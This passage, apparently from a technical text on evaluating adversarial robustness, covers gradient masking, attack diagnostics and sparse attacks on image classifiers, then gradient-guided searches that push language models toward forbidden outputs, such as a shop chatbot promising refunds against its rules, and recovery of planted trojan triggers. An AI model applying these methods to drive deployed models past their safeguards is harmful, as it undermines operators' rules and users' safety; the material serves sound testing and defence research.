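Training can also create maxima that a long step jumps over. A network trained adversarially with FGSM is trained only on full-length perturbations, and it can learn to classify those correctly while still misclassifying shorter ones. Suppose the margin along the FGSM direction is −1 at the clean image, rises to 0.5 at 30 percent of the budget, where the network misclassifies the image, and falls to −2 at the full budget. FGSM steps straight to the full budget and misses the adversarial input that a search with small steps finds on the way.

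This is called catastrophic overfitting. Sriramanan and colleagues report an extreme case in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was higher on images changed by FGSM (96.94 percent) than on clean images (92.89 percent). A seven-step version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 0.82 percent, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to zero.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) tested changes at 20, 60 and 100 percent of the FGSM length. Shorter changes fool a robust network less often than full-length ones, but after catastrophic overfitting, the shorter changes fooled the network more often. The overfitting set in within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that training had put new decision boundaries around the full-length inputs, so the network classified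 those inputs correctly but not the ones nearby.

Two other studies describe the same pattern. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows an FGSM-trained network giving wrong answers over an interval between the clean image and the edge of the budget. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) argues that training with long steps may lower the loss only near the edge, while the loss inside the budget rises. It also finds that images with large gradients are the most likely to trigger the collapse.

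Starting the FGSM step from a random point was an early remedy, but it only works for moderate budgets. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks this way and tested them at a budget of 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten starts. Accuracy under attack was 46.08 percent with a training budget of 8/255 and zero with one of 12/255, even though the larger budget should have made the training harder and the network more robust.

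De Jorge and colleagues add noise of up to twice the budget to each training image, take the FGSM step from there and don't clip the result back to the budget around the clean image. In their plots, the loss surface of a network trained this way has no sharp peak along the FGSM direction. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, the FGSM-trained network had 48.55 percent accuracy on clean images but only 0.08 percent under PGD, while the network trained with noise had 17.12 percent accuracy under PGD. The amount of noise has to match the step size. On CIFAR-10, with noise equal to the budget, a training step of 1.25 times the budget gave 49.68 percent accuracy under attack, and a step of 1.5 times gave zero. More gradient steps in training don't always prevent this collapse in accuracy, which also occurred at large budgets in networks trained with two steps of PGD.

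## When the gradient gives no useful direction

Restarts help when the search climbs properly but ends at a low local maximum, but they do little when it never climbs because the gradient is zero, random or wrong. The two failures look the same because in both cases the search uses all its steps and the model still classifies the image correctly.

A tester can tell these failures apart by comparing the gradient with the objective. If the gradient has length 5, a step of 0.001 along it should raise the objective by about 0.005. When a run has stalled, there are four main possibilities:

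- **A real local maximum.** The objective rose on the way there, and small random moves within the allowed set lower it. The gradient is close to zero, or it points out of the allowed set, so the projection undoes every step.
- **A zero gradient.** It is often zero at the clean image already, and small random moves leave the computed objective unchanged.
- **A noisy gradient.** Two calculations at the same input, or at inputs a tiny distance apart, give very different directions.
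- **A wrong gradient.** It is stable and not zero, but a short step along it doesn't raise the objective by the predicted amount.

A model has gradient masking if its gradients are zero, noisy or wrong while adversarial inputs remain in the allowed set. Mosbach and colleagues found this problem with logit pairing.

### Masking in seven of nine defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause masking by design:

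- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. The model may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels, or its arithmetic may be unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness. If the model changes each image at random before classifying it, the gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often come from running a network many times in a row, with each output as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. If each of 100 rounds scales the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks by a factor of about 5 billion. If each scales it by 1.2, it grows about 80-million-fold.

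"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. None came with a proof of robustness, and all were supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the model's weights. Seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set by the defences' developers. The six kept between 0 and 9 percent accuracy under attack, not counting any adversarial training the developers had added, and the seventh kept 55 percent. The two defences that didn't rely on masking were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47 percent on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which kept 15 percent under a perturbation limit half as large.

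Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a tester can look for in an ordinary evaluation:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradient succeed more often than attacks that do.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial inputs where the gradient search finds none.
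- A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes.

Each sign shows that the search is failing, but masking may not be the cause. PGD can also do worse than FGSM when its steps are very short, as it did on the tabular data described earlier. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not appear in every case of masking, so their absence doesn't prove robustness.

### Defensive distillation and rounding to zero

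Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same size, one after the other. During training, both divide their logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The first network's output probabilities become the training labels for the second, which is the one put into use, with $T$ set back to 1. Because its logits were divided by $T$ during training, the second network learned to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual, and they are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

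Suppose there are two classes, and the logits are 100 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{right}}} = p_{\text{right}} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{wrong}}} = p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{e^{-100}}{1+e^{-100}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the computer stores $p_{\text{right}}$ as exactly 1, and the derivative for the right class is exactly 0. The derivative for the wrong class is only slightly above the smallest positive 32-bit number, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Some processors treat such small numbers as zero. On others, the value usually rounds to zero when backpropagation multiplies it by small weights. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD stays where it started.

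In exact arithmetic the gradient would be tiny but would point the right way, and an L-infinity step needs only its sign. The tester can recover this direction in two simple ways. One is to maximize the margin, $z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}$, instead of the cross-entropy, because its derivatives with respect to the two logits are 1 and −1 however large the logits are. The other is to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the cross-entropy. In the example, the logits become 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the derivatives are −0.27 and 0.27.

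According to Carlini and Wagner, either change made the optimiser from Szegedy and colleagues' original attack work again. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which broke the defence completely, also use logits and so avoid the rounding. But FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by $T$, and they couldn't explain why.

They also varied the temperature on MNIST. The success rate of an older attack had fallen from 91 percent at $T = 1$ to 24 percent at $T = 5$ and 0.5 percent at $T = 100$. But the average size of the change their L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). A higher temperature therefore made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial inputs further away. Distillation may still have had a small real effect. For a random target class, the average L2 change was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks and 1.76 on ordinary ones, and on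 CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 and 0.33.

### Substituting a smooth function on the backward pass

Changing the objective doesn't help when the model itself contains an operation without a useful derivative. Many defences of this kind first clean the image with a function $g$, such as JPEG compression, and then classify the result. The cleaned image is close to the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) makes use of this:

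1. Run the current input $\hat{x}$ forward through the real defence, including $g$, to get the value of the objective $J$.
2. Work backwards through the classifier to get the gradient at the cleaned image $g(\hat{x})$.
3. Skip $g$ on the way back, as if it returned its input unchanged, and use the same gradient for $\hat{x}$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step and repeat.

As a formula,

$$\nabla_x J(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x J(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

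Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and one pixel is 0.52. The classifier receives 0.5 and would still receive 0.5 if the pixel rose to 0.53, so the true derivative is zero. If the objective has a slope of 3 at 0.5, BPDA uses 3 in place of that zero. Two steps of 0.02 take the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the objective rises by about 0.3.

If a layer inside the network has no useful gradient, the tester can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the layer's derivative on the backward pass with that of a smooth function approximating the layer. The forward pass should keep the real layer. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary search because its gradients are only approximate.

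A tester can handle vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. Suppose a defence runs a long optimisation loop $g$ that replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator network can produce. The tester writes the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is the generator, and searches over $z$. Since $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the loop leaves this input unchanged, and the gradient only has to pass through the classifier and the generator. The resulting image must still lie in the allowed set.

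### Averaging over randomness

When a model applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the natural objective is the average over all transformations. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Tramèr and colleagues used against a detector that relies on noise, estimates the gradient of this average from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x J(t(x))\big] \approx \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(t_i(x))$$

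At each step, the tester draws $m$ transformations, computes a gradient for each, averages them and moves the input along the result. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. One draw then has the right sign 54 percent of the time, the average of 100 draws 84 percent, and the average of 400 draws 98 percent. The tester should run the model several times on the final input, because a single wrong answer may be luck.

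The same method can smooth a deterministic model whose gradient changes sharply between neighbouring inputs. The tester adds small random noise to the input and averages over that. But the equality in the formula requires an objective without jumps. If the objective is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it, every gradient is zero, and so is their average. The average *value* still rises as the input approaches the threshold, because the noise carries more of the draws across it. For normal noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the average value is

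$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[J(x+\nu)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[J(x+\nu)\,\nu\big]$$

which the tester can estimate from the model's outputs alone.

### A network built to be discontinuous

Xiao and co-authors designed a defence, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), to make gradients useless. Most networks apply a function called ReLU to the outputs of a layer, which turns negative numbers into zero. k-WTA keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the layer and turns all others into zero:

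$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer sets $k$ as a fixed fraction of the layer's size. With $k = 2$, the layer keeps its two largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so (2.00, 1.51, 1.50, 0.30) becomes (2.00, 1.51, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image makes the middle two outputs swap values, the result is (2.00, 0, 1.51, 0), and two inputs of the next layer jump by about 1.5. Such swaps happen constantly in a large network, and each gradient is valid only until the next swap.

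Tramèr and colleagues included k-WTA among their thirteen defences because a successful defence based on gradient masking would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that k-WTA's developers had tested it with several gradient attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and with a weak attack that reused inputs from another model. A later re-test used 400 steps of PGD and averaged the gradients.

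Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the original PGD evaluation on 100 images and measured 67 percent accuracy. They then averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the input at each step, used more steps, and returned the best point of the run instead of the last one. With these changes, accuracy fell to 9 percent.

Some of this drop was unrelated to gradients. On 23 percent of the images, the original attack reached an adversarial input but then returned a later point that the model classified correctly. Returning those adversarial inputs instead would have lowered the accuracy to about 44 percent by itself. The model's true accuracy under attack may be below 9 percent, because the repaired search was still improving on some images when it ended.

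### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned such diagnoses into six automatic checks:

| Check | What it measures | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Shattered gradients | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10 percent or more on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Random or noisy gradients | EOT |
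| Silent success | The run passes through an adversarial input but returns one that isn't adversarial | A coding error | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps contribute at least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Adjust both |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Put every part into the objective |
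| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A flat region or a poor local maximum | Change the objective |

The tester runs the two gradient checks on about ten images before the attack, since a full attack wastes computing time if the checks fail. The checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure come after the attack. If these find nothing and the attack still fails, the tester tries an unlimited budget. Pintor and colleagues compare this process to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

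They tested the method on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table shows accuracy under the repeated original attack, APGD with two objectives, and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
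| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with a detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Classifier with a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

A tester who ran APGD with both objectives and took the lower figure would have been within 2 points of the repaired result, or below it, on four of the seven defences. The ensemble's developers, for example, had used only 10 steps of PGD. The large gaps are on k-WTA, the random transformations and JPEG compression, where the gradient itself is noisy or missing. A better step rule doesn't fix that. (APGD can't attack the JPEG defence directly, so its figures come from inputs made for the unprotected network.)

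The objectives fail on different defences. Cross-entropy is useless against distillation, for the reason already given. DLR does badly on the classifier with a rejection class because that classifier's scores are almost equal far from the training data, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six recent robust classifiers. With an unlimited budget, it failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried on each model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because a search with an unlimited budget can get stuck far outside the allowed set, and such a failure is weak evidence about the search inside it. One of the six models is by Carmon and co-authors, and even GAMA with five targets lowered a Carmon classifier's accuracy only slightly more than plain PGD did.

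### Searching without gradients

A search that doesn't use the model's gradient tests for masking more directly. The Square attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image within the L-infinity budget and keeps each change that improves the objective. It uses only the model's outputs, so rounding, randomness in the backward pass and missing derivatives don't affect it.

If the Square attack finds adversarial inputs for images on which PGD failed, the gradient search was missing them. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. If Square fails too, that is only weak evidence that no adversarial inputs exist. Pintor and colleagues point out that finding them without gradients is harder and takes more computation, so Square can also miss them. Plain random sampling is even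 less likely to find them. If adversarial inputs fill a billionth of the allowed set, 100,000 random points have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one.

Another check is to find adversarial inputs on a different model and try them on the model under test. Carlini and Wagner found that inputs that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin also fooled a network defended by distillation. Any such input within the budget proves that the allowed set contains a failure for the tested model, even if that model's gradients give no useful direction.

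### Training by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network picks a class at random, partly according to its own probabilities, and training makes correct picks more likely. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77 percent accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 7.0, compared with 5.00 percent for the same network with ordinary training.

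Nearly all of this difference is due to gradient masking. The reward-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.29 percent when Zou and colleagues tested it on adversarial inputs made for the ordinary network with the same norm and budget. They also conclude that reward training makes adversarial inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them.

The results for other budgets contain one of the five warning signs. When the L2 budget rose tenfold, from 0.5 to 5.0, the reward-trained network's accuracy fell only from 71 to 61 percent, while the ordinary network's fell from 54 to 11 percent. The paper describes the slow decline as graceful, but a search that hardly moves would also produce it. The reported average gradient sizes don't settle this, since the average can be large even if the gradient is close to zero on many images. Running the attack on the margin, or counting zero gradients, would help.

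The reward-trained network also lost its advantage under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy was 16.71 percent, compared with 15.42 percent for the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the stronger attack, but they don't state which norm it used. The figures are close to their results for plain PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which were 15.76 and 13.35 percent, so much of the change may come from the norm. The test with transferred inputs is better evidence because it kept the norm and budget fixed.

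Zou and colleagues also combined reward training with adversarial training and claim that this gives two layers of protection. The evidence is mixed. The combined network kept 48.63 percent accuracy under PGD but only 22.56 percent on inputs transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network, so it masks gradients too. Under the full AutoAttack, which includes Square, it kept 32.41 percent, compared with 19.55 percent for ordinary adversarial training. Some of that 13-point lead may be real robustness, but the lead was only about one point on CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. They didn't run an attack designed for the combined network, such as one that averages its unstable gradients over small changes to the input, so the size of the real gain is unknown.

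### Substitute models for a discontinuous classifier

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of adversarially trained networks with a classifier that compares an image's internal features with a typical point for each class and picks the nearest. Each typical point is computed partly from the other images in the same batch, grouped by the class the original layer predicts for them. When one of those predictions changes, the typical points jump, and the final prediction can jump too.

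Wang acknowledges the masking and designs the evaluation to account for it. The attacker uses smooth probabilities on the backward pass, as in BPDA. Wang also runs APGD on two substitute models, the original classifier and a version of the new one with smooth probabilities throughout, and tries the resulting inputs on the real model. The Square attack runs directly on the real model. Wang found that an earlier version of the defence, which relied only on the current batch, had seemed robust only because of masking, and that attacks on the original classifier defeated it.

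The final version improved robust accuracy in all eleven comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.6 points and typically by about 2. These gains are small enough for weaknesses in the evaluation to matter. Wang used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100 for both the old and new classifiers. This favors the new classifier if it needs more steps, as models attacked through BPDA often do. On CIFAR-100, where Wang tested a quarter of the images, a gain of 0.4 points is a net difference of 10 images.

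Wang also reports the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. Taken literally, this can overstate robustness. If two attacks each break a different 30 of 100 images, the lowest accuracy is 70 percent, but only 40 images survive both. The tester should count an image as broken if any attack breaks it.

Attacks on substitute models may also overstate accuracy under attack by a few points. An input that just crosses the original classifier's decision boundary may still be classified correctly by the new one, although a slightly different change would fool both. If this happened on 2 percent of the images, it would produce a typical gain in measured accuracy without any added robustness. Pintor and colleagues' check for transfer failure measures how often this happens, but Wang doesn't give results for the separate attacks.

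## Searching over single pixels and words

PGD moves an input in small steps, which some allowed sets don't permit. For example, a tester may want to know whether a classifier fails when at most 20 pixels change, each to any colour, or when one word in a sentence changes to another.

If an attack may change only, say, 20 pixels, an ordinary gradient step breaks the limit because it changes nearly every pixel a little. The search can keep the changes to the 20 pixels with the largest gradients and restore the rest, but then it uses a gradient computed at the old colours to predict the effect of very different ones. With words, a small gradient step usually changes nothing. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small step away from the embedding of "good" ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word. Rounding to the nearest word usually gives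 "good" again.

The common remedy is to use the gradient only to suggest changes. The search ranks complete changes by their predicted gain, runs the model on some of the promising ones, and accepts a change only if it raises the attack objective. A misleading gradient then wastes model runs, but it can't make the search accept a worse input.

### Scoring a word swap

Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective $J$ with respect to the embedding of one word. The linear approximation behind FGSM also gives a score for replacing that word:

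$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived this score for single characters. They write each character as a one-hot list, with a 1 in the character's own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the predicted gain is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

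A model multiplies a one-hot list by a table of embeddings to get an embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative for entry $b$ is $e_b \cdot g$, so the two formulas agree.

Suppose $g = (0.5, -1.0)$, and the embeddings of two candidate words differ from the current one by $(0.4, -0.4)$ and $(-0.4, -0.5)$. The scores are

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + (-1.0) \times (-0.4) = 0.6, \qquad 0.5 \times (-0.4) + (-1.0) \times (-0.5) = 0.3$$

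The search then runs the model with each word and finds true gains of 0.10 and 0.25. It should accept the word with the gain of 0.25, even though the gradient gave that word the lower score. The gradient ranked the two words wrongly because it only describes the objective near the current word, and both words are far from it.

The scores are still useful because they take little compute to get. One forward and one backward run give the scores of all possible swaps, whereas testing every single-character swap in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 forward runs.

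HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap, but it ranks sequences of swaps by the sum of their predicted gains, not their true ones. It makes up for some of the errors with a beam search, which keeps the ten best partly changed texts at each stage. By changing up to 10 percent of the characters, the search fooled a four-topic news classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People's median accuracy at the same task fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent on the changed texts.

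Swapping whole words is harder to test fairly, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial inputs, for 2 percent of the reviews the model had classified correctly. It's unclear how many they missed, but an allowed set this small is often easy to search completely. A 20-word review with ten permitted replacements per word has only 200 single swaps.

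### A few pixels of any colour

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applies the same remedy to images in which at most $k$ pixels may change. The usual test for this problem is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse PGD with Sparse-RS. Sparse PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step. Sparse-RS gives randomly chosen pixels random extreme colours and keeps a change only if it helps.

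The paper first works out how wrong the gradient can be about a single pixel. Let $\lambda$ be a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. After the colour has moved by a fraction $t$ of the full change $v$, the gradient has changed by at most $\lambda t \|v\|$. Adding up these errors over the whole move gives

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \int_0^1 \lambda t \|v\|^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda \|v\|^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

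where $C$ is the number of colour channels, each of which can move by at most 1. With three channels and $\lambda = 0.2$, the error can reach 0.3, so a predicted gain of 0.14 guarantees nothing.

The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), works as follows:

1. Start with $k$ random pixels in random colours, and compute the objective and its gradient.
2. Score every unchanged pixel by its predicted gain at its best extreme colour. Each channel goes to 1 if its gradient is positive and to 0 otherwise. A channel with value 0.3 and gradient 0.2 would go to 1, for a predicted gain of 0.14.
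3. Score every changed pixel by how much it seems to contribute at present.
4. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high scores, and equally many to restore, favouring low contributions. Early steps swap up to 80 percent of the $k$ pixels and late steps only one or two.
5. Run the model on the result. Keep it if the margin has risen, and otherwise go back.
6. Don't propose the same pixels again until the search has accepted a change.

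The draws in step 4 use probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the standardised score. A high temperature $T$ makes the draw nearly uniform, and a low one nearly always picks the top pixel. GRS uses $T = 4$ for adding and $T = 1$ for restoring, because the gradient predicts the effect of restoring a pixel better than that of adding one. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between score and true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding. The highest-scoring pixels could be the worst ones to add. On one of these models, the top 0.1 percent had an average predicted gain of 0.074, but adding one lowered the margin by 0.020.

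The table shows robust accuracy in percent after 10,000 steps. The sparse PGD column gives the better of its two versions.

| Model | Pixels | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-robust PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
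| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12 | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In the 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the full sparse-AutoAttack in eight, about equal in nine and weaker in one, and it used less than half of the maximum computation. A tester with enough computing time should still run both. Together they lowered accuracy on XCiT-S12 to 23.4 percent, so GRS alone missed adversarial inputs for at least 3 percent of the images.

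Most of GRS's strength comes from checking each change. When GRS accepted every proposal, accuracy under attack rose by 9 to 29 points. Replacing its colour choice with random extreme colours raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points in tests of an earlier version, and choosing pixels uniformly raised it by 0.5 to 1.3. The paper uses a simple model to show why checking helps. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them help the attack, and a set of 20 succeeds if it contains at least 10 helpful ones. A search that accepts every change succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

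The paper attributes sparse PGD's failures to accepting every step, but the test in which GRS also accepted every step is weak evidence for this. The swaps GRS tries are partly random, so they need checking more than sparse PGD's steps do. On the first model in the table, GRS without the check left 26.1 percent of images unbroken, compared with 9.4 percent for sparse PGD.

Older attacks that turn the pixel limit into a continuous problem did much worse than GRS. PGD₀, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), projects each PGD step back to the permitted number of pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the number of changes with a smooth approximation and report beating all competing sparse attacks. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, PGD₀ left 15 to 30 percent of images unbroken and σ-zero 19 to 37 percent, compared with 3 to 12 percent for GRS. The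 comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because it looks for the smallest change and counts colour values instead of whole pixels. On two of the ImageNet models, σ-zero was about as strong as GRS.

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) find that when training limits the number of pixels an attack can change, one-step attacks change the wrong pixels, which leads to catastrophic overfitting. They also find that the loss surface is less smooth with this limit than with L-infinity, L2 or L1 limits.

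### When the output is a text

A classifier picks one class from a fixed list, but a language model writes a text, and many texts can show the same behaviour. A common objective is the log-probability of one fixed target text. Since the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, this is a sum:

$$\log p(t \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a tester wants to know whether any input makes a shop's chatbot promise a refund against the shop's rules. The target text is "We will refund you", and the chatbot always writes the most likely next token. At first "We" has a probability of 0.01 and each later token has a probability of 0.9, so the target has a probability of 0.007. The search raises the probability of "We" to 0.45, which makes the target 45 times as likely, at 0.33. But "Sorry" has a probability of 0.55 as the first token, so the chatbot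 still refuses.

An output may contain the target text without being a promise, for instance if it continues "if you have the receipt, which you don't". An input may also lead the chatbot to write "Your money is on its way back" while the probability of the target text falls almost to zero. So neither a high nor a low maximum of the objective establishes whether an input can produce the behaviour.

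Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* when they tested chat models for abusive language. They counted an attack as successful if a listed word appeared anywhere in the output. In a few cases the word appeared, but the rest of the output took it back as a joke or called it inappropriate.

Gradient ascent on a measure of the behaviour itself would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to generate the whole output and backpropagation would have to run through every token. A search that uses the gradient only to suggest swaps avoids some of this computation. It can rank the swaps by the target text's probability, then generate full answers for the best few and check those answers directly for the behaviour. The tester should also try several target texts, since one wording may be unlikely for reasons unrelated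 to the behaviour.

### Planting an adversarial input

A tester can check a search by running it on a problem that has a solution by construction. If the search finds nothing there, the search is at fault. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for image classifiers:

1. Take one test image, and draw random points well inside its allowed set and others on the edge.
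2. Run them all through the network except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the inner points and one for the edge points. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every edge point is now an adversarial input, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used model runs, to see how easy the problem is.

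The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. In one evaluation, the attack scored 0.04, and the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 percent to at most 1 percent.

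For defences with a detector, the planted inputs must also get past it. Zimmermann and colleagues add a second version in which the attack must find inputs that the detector rejects, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary version by luck. One such attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack designed for that defence scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

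Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the model's prediction even when it was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected an error. The test can't catch this, because the new classifier is always right on the unmodified image. In the other, the problem was too easy, and random points succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. A problem can also be so hard that even an attack that works well on the real defence fails. Passing the test is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the attack is strong enough.

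### Known answers for text

Carlini and colleagues built similar tests for text by brute force. They put many different short token sequences in front of the start of a Wikipedia passage and recorded what GPT-2, an early language model, wrote next. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they tried up to a million. GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but with "The first name [" in front it would probably write a closing bracket. They chose rare outputs of this kind, with a frequency of about one in a million, and tested whether two published attacks could find any input that produced them.

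ARCA changes one token at a time, using gradients to choose candidates and exact calculations to pick among them. GBDA uses gradient steps to adjust the token probabilities, then samples a text from them. The table shows the share of tests each method passed, with more tokens to change in later rows.

| Tokens the attack may change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
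| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100 percent only because the test was built from inputs it had already found. A fresh random search with a million tries would find a one-in-a-million input about 63 percent of the time. That may be far more model runs than ARCA used, so the table doesn't show that ARCA is worse than random search with the same number of runs. It does show that when either attack failed, this was almost no evidence that the model was robust. On related models that also accept images, a search over pixels produced the unwanted output every time, though with no real limit on how much the pixels could change.

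### Recovering planted triggers

The right answers are also known in contests on planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, in which the organisers trained a language model to write 100 target texts, each in response to ten secret trigger texts. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

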